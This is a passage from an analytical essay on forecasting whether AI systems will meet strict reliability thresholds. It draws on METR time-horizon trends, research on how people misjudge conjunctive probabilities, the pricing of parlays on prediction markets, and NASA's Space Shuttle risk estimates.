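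The hazard rate appears to fall rather than stay constant. Gus Hamilton, whose work METR drew on for its own test, fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, K, that lets the hazard rate rise or fall. The rate is constant if K is 1 and falls if K is below 1. K was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6.

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate means that more of the failures happen early, so short tasks fail more often than the half-life model predicts. With a Weibull shape parameter (K) of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/69, and the delay between reaching 50% and 99% success on tasks of the same length grows from 24 months to 41. The logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, or slightly better, and implies a delay of only 31 months if the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon. We can't tell from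 existing results which curve is right.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling hazard rate, even if the rate is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have one of 8 hours. The 50% horizon for the whole set is about an hour and a half, and the 99% horizon is about 49 seconds, or 1/110 as long. Someone who can recognise the easier tasks in advance and hand over only those gets a 99% horizon of seven minutes.

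### From test tasks to real work

All these delays are proportional to the doubling time. With the long-run trend's doubling time of seven months, the wait for a 99% horizon is 43 months under a constant hazard rate and 54 months under the logistic curve. With a doubling time of two months, the waits would be 12 and 15 months.

There are recent arguments for both shorter and longer doubling times. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Much of the gain seems to come from AI doing AI research. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months. However, the investigation measured general capability, and doubling the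 pace of general progress may not double the growth rate of time horizons, especially at 99% reliability.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the usual figure already overstates how fast AI is improving at real work. In data OpenAI released on its staff's internal use of AI, the length of task that AI could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected, because designers need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and those are tidier than most jobs.

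Kwa and colleagues had looked for this problem by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or resources that can run out. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, but success rates had improved just as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, while they judged that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Their finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's data, which come from work well outside the range they tested. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to establish a new doubling time, but it is a good reason to widen the forecast towards later dates for questions about ordinary work.

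The type of work can affect the crossing date as much as the required success rate does. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. If horizons double every four months, vision-based tasks lag by 21 to 27 months, which is about the delay from raising the bar from 50% to 99% under a constant hazard rate.

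### Human reliability as the bar

A fixed percentage may be the wrong standard, because people don't meet it. The professionals whose times set the task lengths succeeded about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half. At twelve hours their success rate was still over 20%, whereas a half-life of an hour and a half would predict less than 1%. Extending their fitted curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%. Some critics conclude that an AI system shouldn't have to complete month-long tasks 50% or 80% of the time to count as human-level, and that the bar at each length should be the human success rate at that length.

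GPT-5 was more reliable than the hired professionals on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. The task length at which models match people also doubled about every two months, over a period in which the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months.

But this measure depends on where two gently sloping curves cross, so a slight change in either slope can move the result enormously. For Opus 4.5, the crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If skilled people with better incentives were about twice as successful on the longest tasks, it would drop to 36 minutes.

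The human results are probably too low. Kwa and colleagues encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, and METR adds that participants often failed for reasons unrelated to the tasks' difficulty. An employee with a deadline, a colleague to ask and another day to finish would do better. Until someone measures people under those conditions, the human-reliability bar is more useful as a principle than as a number.

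Capping the required reliability at the human level works well for questions about replacing workers. An employer who accepts that staff get one claim in 50 wrong has no reason to demand 99.9% from software, unless the software's mistakes are worse or harder to catch. The cap works poorly when the resolution criteria state a number of clean trials, since the criteria apply whether or not any human could meet them. Even then, human error rates can show that a bar is very high. If people slip on between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks, the range behind METR's 99.5% ceiling, a skilled person has at best about a 61% chance of completing 100 trivial tasks without an error, and almost no person could complete 1,000.

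### The requirement inside a published timeline

The choice of bar also affects forecasts that don't appear to be about reliability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes expected dates for an "automated coder", an AI system that could do all the programming at an AI company. Its forecast extends the time-horizon trend until it reaches a required length, so the result depends on both the length and the success rate chosen. Naam's comparison of *AI 2027* with OpenAI's internal data uses an 80% success rate.

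The group has reduced the required length from three years to one. On a steady trend with a doubling every four months, this saves 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. With the length unchanged, lowering the required success rate from 80% to 50% would save nine months, and raising it from 80% to 99% would add about 21 months.

The table shows a simple extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, using a 2,000-hour working year, a four-month doubling time and the fivefold logistic curve. It illustrates how the requirement works and is not the AI Futures Project's own forecast, which uses a more complicated model.

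| Success rate required | One-year tasks | Three-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | mid-2028 | early 2029 |
| 80% | spring 2029 | late 2029 |
| 99% | early 2031 | late summer 2031 |

Dates in the 80% row would be about four months later if they started from the standard curve's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, which is 1 hour 10 minutes. Every date in the table also depends on extending a trend from tasks of at most 30 hours to tasks of 2,000 hours or more. METR considers it hazardous even to discuss horizons of months or years, because its tasks are self-contained and most projects of that length involve working with other people.

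The AI Futures Project also allows that each doubling may take less time than the last. Kwa and colleagues give a reason to expect this eventually. A system that could do every task human experts can do, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate, but a horizon that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite.

The choice of bar matters much less if growth accelerates. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Cutting the required task length from three years to one at 80% success then saves about two months instead of six. The wait between 50% and 99% success on one-year tasks shrinks from 31 months to about 10.

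Nobody has much data on whether doublings will speed up, or how fast. According to METR, changing that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. That 22-year range is several times wider than the difference between any two dates in the table, so forecasters should spend more time on this parameter than on whether the requirement is one year or three. The success rate also deserves more attention than the task length, particularly if doublings don't speed up, since going from 80% to 99% then adds more than three times as many months as going from one year to three.

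## How people judge the chance that everything goes right

A forecaster who knows the single-trial success rate can calculate the chance of a long run without a failure, but many people judge it intuitively. Psychologists have tested such judgements for more than fifty years, mostly with marbles and spinners whose odds they control. They have found that people usually overestimate the chance of a conjunctive event, which requires several things all to happen.

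Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between betting on a single event and betting on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the odds for one set of bets, in which players drew marbles and put each one back before drawing again.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
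| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, picking the less likely bet both times. Seven in a row has the same form as a no-failure threshold, and at least one in seven the same form as pass@k. Someone with these preferences would tend to pay too much for a contract on the strict outcome and too little for one on the lenient outcome. The choices don't show how large the mistake is, though, because a person who overrated seven in a row by only three percentage points would still have chosen it.

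*Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) describes an earlier experiment by Slovic, in which people were much more willing to bet on four events all happening than on one event with the same overall chance. (Four independent events that each have an 84% chance are about as likely to all happen as one event with even odds.) In Fischhoff's own study, people saw three spinners, each partly black, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. The true chance was 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%, depending on the set of spinners. In some versions the spinners stood for a lottery with a $100 prize, or for the steps by which a leaking waste site could make someone ill. Fewer than half consistently rated the three-part event as no more likely than its least likely part. Even those who did tended to overestimate the smallest chances.

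In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) varied whether the events were repeated or unique, whether one caused the next, and whether people answered in percentages or in chances. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, but all of them led people to overestimate the chance that every event would happen.

### The size of the error

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured the error by comparing people's estimates with true probabilities they had learned from experience. The 29 participants were students, most of whom had taken a statistics course. They saw five boxes on a screen, each with a fixed mix of solid and striped marbles, from 20% to 95% solid. Each student watched 40 draws from each box, then estimated the chances of single draws and of pairs of draws, such as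 a solid marble from the green box and a striped one from the red box. They then watched another 40 draws from each box and answered again. More accurate answers improved their chance of a bonus.

Participants overestimated the chances of single draws by an average of 3 percentage points in the first round and 4 in the second. They overestimated the chances of pairs by 18 points and then 17. The extra experience helped them rank the pairs more accurately, and the correlation between their estimates and the true chances rose from 0.41 to 0.62. About half of their estimates for pairs were conjunction errors, meaning that they rated two things happening together as more likely than one of the two alone.

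Doctors make the same mistake about their own specialties. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, surveyed 215 physicians about outcomes that require two steps. Obstetricians considered whether a baby in a difficult position during labour would turn and then be delivered vaginally from the new position. Lung specialists considered whether a nodule was cancerous and whether a biopsy would detect the cancer. Each doctor estimated the chance of each step and of the overall outcome. Since the estimate for the second step assumes that the first has happened, the overall estimate should equal the product of the two, even if the steps are related.

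Only one of the 215 doctors gave an overall probability that exactly equalled the product of their probabilities for the two steps, and 78% rated the overall outcome at least as likely as one of its steps. The doctors had qualified an average of 27 years earlier, but those with more experience did no better.

| Who judged | Conditions | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 students | After 40 draws from each box | 18 points |
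| 27 of the same students | After 80 draws from each box | 17 points |
| 21 other students | From memory | 20 points |
| 20 other students | With their own single-draw estimates in view | 8 points |
| 67 obstetricians | Overall chance first, then the steps | 13 points |
| 64 other obstetricians | The steps first, then the overall chance | 18 points |
| 84 lung specialists | Overall chance first, then the steps | 20 points |

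The table measures the students' errors against the true probability, but the doctors' errors against the product of their own estimates for the two steps. A doctor whose estimates for the steps were wrong could therefore be further from the true probability than the table shows.

Forecasting questions usually concern events that will happen once or not at all. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, asked 39 people about such events in politics, science, sport and other fields. On average, the respondents gave a 15% chance that the United States would adopt an open border policy, a 46% chance that it would make English its official language, and a 26% chance that it would do both. Khemlani and colleagues call placing the joint estimate between the other two "splitting the difference".

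In 56% of cases, a person's estimates for each of two events and for both happening were mathematically impossible together, because they implied a negative probability for some combination of the events. The estimate for both can be too low as well as too high. If two events have chances of 70% and 75%, the chance of both must be at least 45%, so an estimate of 40% is impossible.

### What reduces it

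The fourth row of the table comes from Nilsson and colleagues' second experiment, with 41 new students and four boxes. Half the students worked from memory. The others could see their own estimates for single draws written on the boxes while they judged the pairs, and this cut the average overestimate from 20 points to 8. The notes only repeated what the students had already worked out, so the improvement must have come from having less to hold in mind.

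The average of 8 points obscures large differences between students. By the last round, eight of the 20 students with notes made conjunction errors on fewer than a tenth of the pairs, and six made them on more than nine-tenths. Notes helped the students who were inclined to multiply, but made the others more consistent in using a method that gives answers that are too high.

Judging the parts first reduces errors much less. Arkes and colleagues had one group of obstetricians estimate both steps before the overall chance, and 70% still made a conjunction error, compared with 75% of the group that estimated the overall chance first. In Khemlani and colleagues' experiment, the share of impossible answers fell from 62% to 51% when people judged the two events separately before judging them together.

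*The Conjunction Effect* reports that the conjunction error remained common even when people got incentives and feedback for correct answers.

People sometimes make fewer conjunction errors when asked for counts instead of probabilities. In the best-known demonstration of the error, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination, and in some versions more than 80% rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "bank teller". Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, note that the error rate typically falls to 20–40% when people estimate how many women like Linda fit each description. But in an experiment of their own on everyday weather, the two ways of asking produced similar error rates.

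The most effective of these remedies is to write down p and k before giving an estimate. This is easy to do, but it works only if the forecaster then does the right calculation.

### Anchoring, averaging and noise

Tversky and Kahneman explain the error by anchoring, starting from a number already at hand and adjusting it too little. Someone told that each draw has a 90% chance of success starts at 90% and doesn't come down far enough. They showed the effect with high school students who had five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Anchoring also explains why people underrate the chance of at least one success, since they start from the low chance of success on a single try and don't go up far enough. But the explanation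 doesn't specify how far people will adjust.

The weighted-average model is more exact. It holds that people combine two probabilities by averaging them, with more weight on the lower one:

$$\text{judged chance of both} = \beta \times \text{lower} + (1-\beta) \times \text{higher}$$

Nilsson and colleagues set β, the weight on the less likely event, at 0.8, a value that earlier simulations and experiments had supported. Suppose 50% of the marbles in one box are solid and 80% in another. Multiplication gives a 40% chance of drawing a solid marble from both, while the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 56%. The weighted average is never lower than the probability of the less likely event, so it always overestimates when the events are independent. But its answers rise and fall with the true ones, which would explain why experience improved the students' rankings without changing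 the bias.

Costello and Watts argue instead that people follow probability theory but have unreliable memories. In their model, a person judges an event's probability by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with a small probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

$$P + d(1 - 2P)$$

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. With d at 0.1, a true chance of 10% becomes 18% and a true chance of 90% becomes 82%. Two uncertain events rarely both happen, so noise usually raises the estimated chance that both will.

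Costello and Watts base their argument mainly on answers to questions about Irish weather. For any two events, such as cloudy and cold, the separate probabilities must add up to the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. Across 83 people and 12 pairs of events, the two sums differed by an average of only 0.66 on a 100-point scale, although 49% of the estimates for both were conjunction errors. They argue that there is no reason to expect a rule of thumb to produce errors that cancel so closely.

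The weighted average also produces these results if people reverse the weights when they judge the chance of at least one event. With chances of 50% and 80%, the judged chance of both is 56% and the judged chance of at least one is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%. These add up to 130%, as do 50% and 80%. The other sums that Costello and Watts tested are also the same under both explanations if people judge the chance that something won't happen as one minus the chance that it will. So the cancellation doesn't favour noise over averaging.

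They also found that people with noisier answers made more conjunction errors, with a correlation of 0.57. But they estimated each person's noise from sums that include judgements of how likely two things are to happen together, so anyone who overrates that chance, for whatever reason, will look noisy. Nilsson and colleagues measured noise more directly in their first experiment by asking every question twice, and found almost no correlation with conjunction errors. In their second experiment, the students who made the most conjunction errors were also the most consistent.

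Noise probably accounts for part of the overestimate. In the first marble experiment, the students' average answers for single draws fit a noise level, d, of a little under 0.2. That would raise a true chance of 25%, the expected average for randomly chosen pairs, by 9 or 10 percentage points, but the actual error was 17 or 18 points.

Averaging doesn't explain all the results either. About 12% of the doctors rated the overall outcome as more likely than either step, but an average can't be higher than both of the numbers it combines. If everyone averaged, almost every judgement would be a conjunction error, but in most of these experiments only about half were. Some people clearly multiply. In the first marble experiment, the weighted average predicted 14 of 19 students better than multiplication did in the first round, and 13 of 21 in the second. This comparison leaves out students whose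 repeated answers didn't agree, including ten of the 29 in the first round, and noise might have described their answers best.

The three explanations lead to very different predictions for a strict question about AI. The table extends them to ten independent trials, with d set to 0.1 for noise.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of ten successes | 35% | 90% |
| Anchoring on p | Between 35% and 90% | Between 90% and 99% |
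| Weighted average | 90% | 99% |
| Noise | 38% | 82% |

For a very reliable system, noise leads people to underestimate the chance that every trial succeeds, while anchoring and weighted averaging lead them to overestimate it. Weighted averaging also implies that the number of trials doesn't affect their estimates, which is hard to believe. *The Conjunction Effect* reports that people rated combinations of three statements as less likely than combinations of two, so they make some allowance for the number. Anchoring seems the best guide to estimates for long runs, although it gives only a range.

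### From marbles to AI systems

None of these experiments tested practised forecasters or language models. The results from doctors do show that expertise in a subject isn't enough to make people multiply the probabilities, but people who regularly trade on strict questions may know to do so. The prices of parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all occur, are better evidence about these traders.

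Most of the numerical results also come from questions about two events, usually with middling probabilities. A no-failure threshold for AI more often involves ten or a hundred trials, each with a high chance of success. If each trial has a 90% chance of success, someone who gives 90% as the chance that two trials both succeed is only 9 points too high. For ten trials, the same answer is 55 points too high. Bar-Hillel's seven draws are the closest match, but her bets show only the direction of the error. The overestimates of 13 to 20 points in the experiments are therefore not a suitable standard correction to the price of a ten-trial contract.

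Unlike the marbles and spinners, AI trials often aren't independent. Nilsson and colleagues expect people to combine probabilities in the same way whether or not the events are related, and Khemlani and colleagues' figures support this. In eight of their 16 pairs of events, one event made the other more likely. The average estimate that both would happen was about 37%, while the product of the average estimates for the separate events was 17%. In the other eight pairs, one event made the other less likely, and the corresponding figures were 29% and 13%. The estimates were about twice the product in both groups, although the correct answer is above the product in the first group and below it in the second. On 28% of trials, people's estimates were close to the product, which was also wrong because the events weren't independent.

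An answer that ignores the number of trials can be right if the trials all succeed or fail together. For example, if a booking system is down one day in ten and bookings fail only when it is down, ten bookings made on the same day have a 90% chance of all succeeding, the same as a single booking.

In Li and colleagues' repeated runs of business tasks, whether anchoring or multiplying gives the closer estimate depends on the model. For the chance that Claude Opus 5 would succeed 20 times out of 20 on a randomly chosen task, someone who anchored completely and answered with its single-trial success rate would have been 19 percentage points too high, while someone who raised that rate to the 20th power would have been 47 points too low. For Kimi-K3, the first person would have been 44 points too high and the second 13 points too low.

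## The record of markets, forecasting platforms and engineers

A parlay is a bet that pays out only if every part of it happens, so its price shows whether bettors discount enough for that requirement. Traders call each part a leg, and an exchange usually sells each leg as a separate contract too. If the legs are independent and accurately priced, the fair price of the parlay is the product of the leg prices.

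Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, compared the two on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on real-world events. Moshrefi first checked the legs, using about 23 million trades on the winners of basketball, baseball and ice hockey games between March and mid-May 2026. Between 30 minutes and four hours before a market closed, prices matched the results almost exactly. They were much less accurate in the last ten minutes, when teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

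For the parlays, Moshrefi took 15 days of trades and kept only those that combined different games and had every leg inside the accurate window. That left 12,639 trades, each with two to eleven legs. The last two columns of the table apply the results to a hypothetical parlay whose legs cost 80 cents each.

| Legs | Median ratio of price to product | Product of 80-cent legs | Price at that ratio |
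|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.991 | 64.0 cents | 63.4 cents |
| 3 | 0.995 | 51.2 cents | 50.9 cents |
| 4 | 0.999 | 41.0 cents | 40.9 cents |
| 5 | 1.01 | 32.8 cents | 33.1 cents |
| 8 | 1.07 | 16.8 cents | 18.0 cents |
| 10 | 1.22 | 10.7 cents | 13.1 cents |
| 11 | 1.31 | 8.6 cents | 11.3 cents |

The typical parlay of up to four legs wasn't overpriced. The students in the marble experiments overrated pairs of draws by 17 or 18 points, so whoever sets these prices is doing something different. Even at eleven legs, the excess in this example is under three cents. Someone who thought each leg had an 82% chance instead of 80%, and then multiplied correctly, would arrive at the same price. The figures for the longest parlays are also uncertain, because Moshrefi had fewer than 70 trades at those lengths.

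If the 22% markup on ten-leg parlays carried over to AI, a contract paying a dollar for ten successes in ten trials would sell for about 43 cents instead of 35 when the chance of success per trial is p = 0.9. The same markup can't apply to very reliable systems. At p = 0.99 the fair price is 90 cents, and adding 22% would bring it to $1.10, more than the contract could pay. About 98% of the parlay trades were at prices below 60 cents, so they are weak evidence of how traders would price a long run that will probably succeed.

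The parlays also lost more often than these ratios can explain. Those priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those at 40 cents about 30%. The average parlay cost only about 3% more than the product of its legs' prices, or roughly one cent on a 30-cent contract. Most of the remaining five-point shortfall on 30-cent parlays probably comes from legs that won less often than their prices implied. Fifteen days of sport contain only a few hundred games, and if thousands of parlays shared the same popular favourites, a few upsets would have made many of them lose together. Buyers may also have favoured overpriced teams. The ratio of price to product is the better measure of how well the market combines probabilities, because it doesn't depend on who won.

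### Markup or belief

A parlay's price can be high even when nobody has misjudged the odds. Kalshi sells parlays through requests for quotes, in which a buyer names a combination and dealers reply with a price. The dealers need to make a profit, and they may charge extra because a parlay is harder to price than a single game.

Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *ParlayMarket*, collected such quotes for 33 two-leg parlays, each pairing a basketball game with a tennis match. (Moshrefi is a co-author, so the two studies aren't fully independent.) All 33 quotes were above the product of the two legs' prices, with a median excess of about 10 cents. Thirteen were above the price of the cheaper leg, even though the probability of two events both happening can't exceed the probability of either one, however they are related.

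In the worst case, the parlay's two legs cost 82 and 14 cents, which multiply to 11.5 cents, but the best quote for the parlay was 80 cents. A buyer could instead have bought the 14-cent leg alone, which pays whenever the parlay pays and sometimes when it doesn't.

These quotes were only offers, though, and a dealer who doesn't want a small or awkward bet can name an unreasonable price. Seven of the 33 quotes equaled the price of the first leg, which a cautious dealer might choose to avoid any risk of loss. For example, a dealer who sells the parlay for 29 cents and buys that leg for 29 cents can't lose money, because the leg wins whenever the parlay does. A person who forgot the second leg would give the same quote, but a dealer with a pricing model seems less likely to make that mistake. Rana and colleagues treat Kalshi's parlay prices as inflated offers and correct for the markup before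 using them to estimate probabilities.

Moshrefi lists three possible causes of the excess in actual trades: a fee, a charge for the risk of misjudging the joint probability, or buyers overpaying because they enjoy a small chance of a large prize. None of these requires a mistaken belief, since lottery players can know the odds and still buy a ticket. A fourth possibility is that buyers overrate the chance that every leg will win. Moshrefi's data can't separate the first three or rule out the fourth.

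Prices on both sides of the same parlay would help distinguish a dealer's markup from a belief that the parlay is more likely than the product of its legs implies. Suppose that product is 35 cents. If the dealer charges 43 cents for "yes" and 73 cents for "no", the dealer is in effect buying "yes" at 27 cents and selling it at 43. The midpoint is 35, so the excess is a markup. If "yes" costs 43 cents and "no" costs 59, the dealer is in effect buying "yes" at 41 cents. The midpoint is then 42, and the dealer seems to believe that the parlay is more likely than the product implies.

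Rana and colleagues measured this gap between buying and selling prices in a separate sample of Kalshi parlays. It averaged 26 cents for two legs, 22 for three, 15 for four and 9 for five or more. Half the two-leg gap is 13 cents, more than the median excess in the 33 quotes, so the midpoints of those quotes may well have been close to the product. That favours the markup explanation, although the two samples contain different parlays. Enough competition should shrink a markup, but choosing the best prices from all the dealers, an average of 4.5 quotes per parlay, narrowed the gap by only 0.2 cents.

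None of this would show what buyers believe. A buyer who thinks a 41-cent parlay has a 60% chance of winning will pay 41 cents, and the trade will look correctly priced. To measure that belief, a researcher would have to ask buyers for a probability before they saw a price, and pay them according to a proper scoring rule. The researcher could then distinguish a taste for long odds from a mistake by showing some buyers the product of the legs' probabilities and seeing whether they still bought.

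A market can price a conjunctive event well even when many of its customers can't, provided that the people setting the prices know how to multiply probabilities and have good prices for the individual events. Dealers pricing a contract on an AI system's next ten trials would usually lack those individual prices, because nobody trades the trials one by one. They would have to estimate p, the probability of success on a single trial, from test results.

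The dealer would also have to estimate how far the trials share causes of failure, a problem that Moshrefi avoided by using only separate games. Differences between tasks also raise the fair price. In the earlier beta-binomial example with a standard deviation of 9 points, the fair price of ten successes on one task was 47 cents, or 36% above the naive 35. That excess is larger than Moshrefi found at ten or eleven legs, yet the price would be correct. A price above $p^k$ is therefore evidence that an AI contract is overpriced only if the trials are known to be independent.

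### Do ordinary questions resolve "no" too often?

Most forecasting questions aren't split into parts that are priced separately, so the only check is to compare prices or forecasts with what happened. Metaculus made this comparison in its 2016 *Analysis of 20,000 predictions*, which covered the first 48 of its questions to resolve. Its better forecasters were well calibrated on unlikely events, but the events they thought very likely happened less often than they expected.

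The analysis offers two explanations. One is that a likely event can fail to happen in many ways, each improbable and easy to overlook, while an unlikely event can usually happen in only one or two ways. The other is that Metaculus's detailed criteria often require several conditions to be met for a "yes", and the extra detail can make the scenario sound more plausible.

Both explanations are reasonable, but the analysis tests neither. Its forty-eight questions also leave very few in each probability range. Testing the second explanation would require counting the conditions in each resolved question and checking whether overestimates grow with the count. Later, much larger studies of prediction markets don't do this either, but they show whether "yes" is overpriced in general.

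| Group of questions | Number | How far prices exceeded the share resolving "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, about a named company or person | 6,386 | 4.5 points |
| Kalshi, about the economy, indices or asset prices | 114,802 | 0.2 points |
| Manifold, "Will I ...?" | 6,150 | 4.4 points |
| Manifold, about outside events | 6,272 | 0.9 points |

The Kalshi figures come from *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), which excludes parlays. It averages the prices traders paid during the first 80% of each market's trading, before the answer became obvious. In markets about a named company or person, "yes" was overpriced at every price level, most of all in the middle. Contracts priced in the forties resolved "yes" only 37% of the time. Over the whole life of these markets, the average gap between the price and the rate of "yes" outcomes falls to 2.3 points, because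 late prices have already moved towards the answer.

Bartlett and O'Hara compared traders who post offers with traders who accept them. Those who accepted offers bought "yes" too readily in markets that mostly ended in "no", and those who posted offers profited, earning an average of 1.91 cents per contract before fees. Experience hasn't removed the bias. Through 2023 and 2024, traders who posted offers won about as often as they would have if the other side's choices were unrelated to the results. By early 2026, they were winning 10 to 18 percentage points more often than that.

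The Manifold results are a reason for caution about placing AI questions in the worse group just because they often name a company. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) separated markets in which users asked about their own futures from markets about outside events, including technology releases. Prices for outside events were nearly accurate, and most of the overpricing was in the personal questions. Among markets with a final price between 20% and 80%, the gap between prices and outcomes was 9.4 points for personal questions and 1.2 points for the others.

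The difference seems to arise in the first day of trading. Nearly all markets of both kinds open at 50%, although fewer than half resolve "yes". That day, human traders other than the market's creator lower the price by an average of 4.5 points for outside events but only 0.8 points for people's own goals, as if a stated intention were good evidence of success. They lower it by 6.4 points in markets about something the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill.

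Seventy-one of the personal questions are close to no-failure thresholds, because they ask whether someone will quit a habit or stay off something for a set time, and a single lapse can mean failure. Their prices averaged 55.0%, and 52.1% of the questions resolved "yes". That gap of 2.9 points has a standard error of 3.9, so the true gap could easily be zero or twice the average gap for personal questions. It is certainly not the kind of error that people made with marbles.

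A forecaster also gains little by subtracting the average bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng fitted a correction to older Manifold markets and applied it to newer ones. The Brier score for personal questions improved by 1.5%, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Prices for these questions were poor mainly because they didn't separate the people who would succeed from those who wouldn't, and adjusting the price can't add that information. For a strict AI question, a set of repeated runs is likely to help far more than a correction for optimism.

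Data from Polymarket, another large exchange, provide limited evidence of the same pattern. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) covers 160 markets priced at 55 cents or less. If the prices had been accurate, about 60 markets would have resolved "yes", but 50 did. The paper describes the sample as too small to establish a bias.

The direction of the error varies by market. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) uses 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and finds that prices sit too close to 50% in political markets and too far from it in short-term weather markets. If prices are too close to 50%, a contract at 80 cents is too cheap, and a forecaster who lowered the implied probability to correct for optimism would increase the error.

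The evidence suggests that "yes" is overpriced by one to five cents on many questions, with the largest errors at middling prices. Nobody has shown that the excess is larger for questions with more conditions. A trader looking at an AI contract with four conditions should still multiply their probabilities, but shouldn't assume that other traders have failed to do so.

### 135 Shuttle flights

Engineers have faced no-failure questions for much longer than forecasting platforms have, and the Space Shuttle provides an unusually clear record. In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident (the Rogers Commission). In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in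 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the lowest.

The Shuttle eventually flew 135 times. If every flight carried the same independent risk, the two estimates imply very different records.

| Risk per flight | Chance of 135 flights without a loss | Expected losses | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
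| 1 in 100 | 26% | 1.35 | 39% |

NASA lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th, in 2003. Over the whole program, that is one loss in about 68 flights. Two losses are too few to measure the risk well, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The engineers' estimate is well within that range, while the managers' estimate is far outside it.

For any one flight, the engineers' and managers' forecasts were close. The engineers gave a 99% chance of success and the managers 99.999%, and it would have taken a very large number of flights to tell the two apart by Brier score. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the *Challenger* disaster. At a risk of 1 in 100, such a record has a 79% chance, so it fit the engineers' estimate almost as well as the managers'. By the exact version of the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the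 risk after 24 clean flights is about 12%. The rule of succession, applied at that point with a uniform prior, would have given the remaining 111 flights an 18% chance of passing without a loss, which was a crude forecast but far better than the official one.

Feynman also cited a base rate from the range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that a modern rocket with carefully chosen and inspected parts might do better than 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. A manager who claimed 1 in 100,000 was claiming a failure rate about four thousand times lower than the historical one, and needed very strong evidence for it.

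Hot gas had already damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights that NASA counted as successes. Managers were reassured that the gas had eaten only a third of the way through a seal, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so the damage was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. Similarly, insulating foam had broken off and struck Shuttles on many missions before a piece made a fatal hole in *Columbia*'s wing.

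A record of passes and failures leaves out mistakes that an agent made and then repaired, which can warn of later failures. An AI agent that deletes the wrong file and then restores it from a backup gets the same mark as one that never touched it. A forecaster with only 20 runs, all of them passes, may learn more about the next hundred by reading through them for mistakes that the agent happened to repair than by looking at the score.

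The seals also show how a shared cause can make a backup fail too. Each joint had two seals, one behind the other. If each seal failed once in 100 flights and the failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 10,000 flights. But cold makes rubber stiff, and *Challenger* took off on a much colder morning than any earlier Shuttle, so the cold impaired both seals at once. It is also a mistake to assume independent failures when one copy of a language model checks another, because both copies are likely to misread the same ambiguous instruction.

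Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA reassessed the risk of all its flights, using what its engineers had learned since. It estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 10 per flight for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. These estimates benefit from hindsight, but if they are right, even the engineers had been too optimistic about the shuttle in 1986. At 1 in 10 per flight, the first 25 flights had a 7% chance of passing without a loss. Even if the other 110 had all been as safe as the last, the chance of completing all 135 without a loss would have been about 2%.

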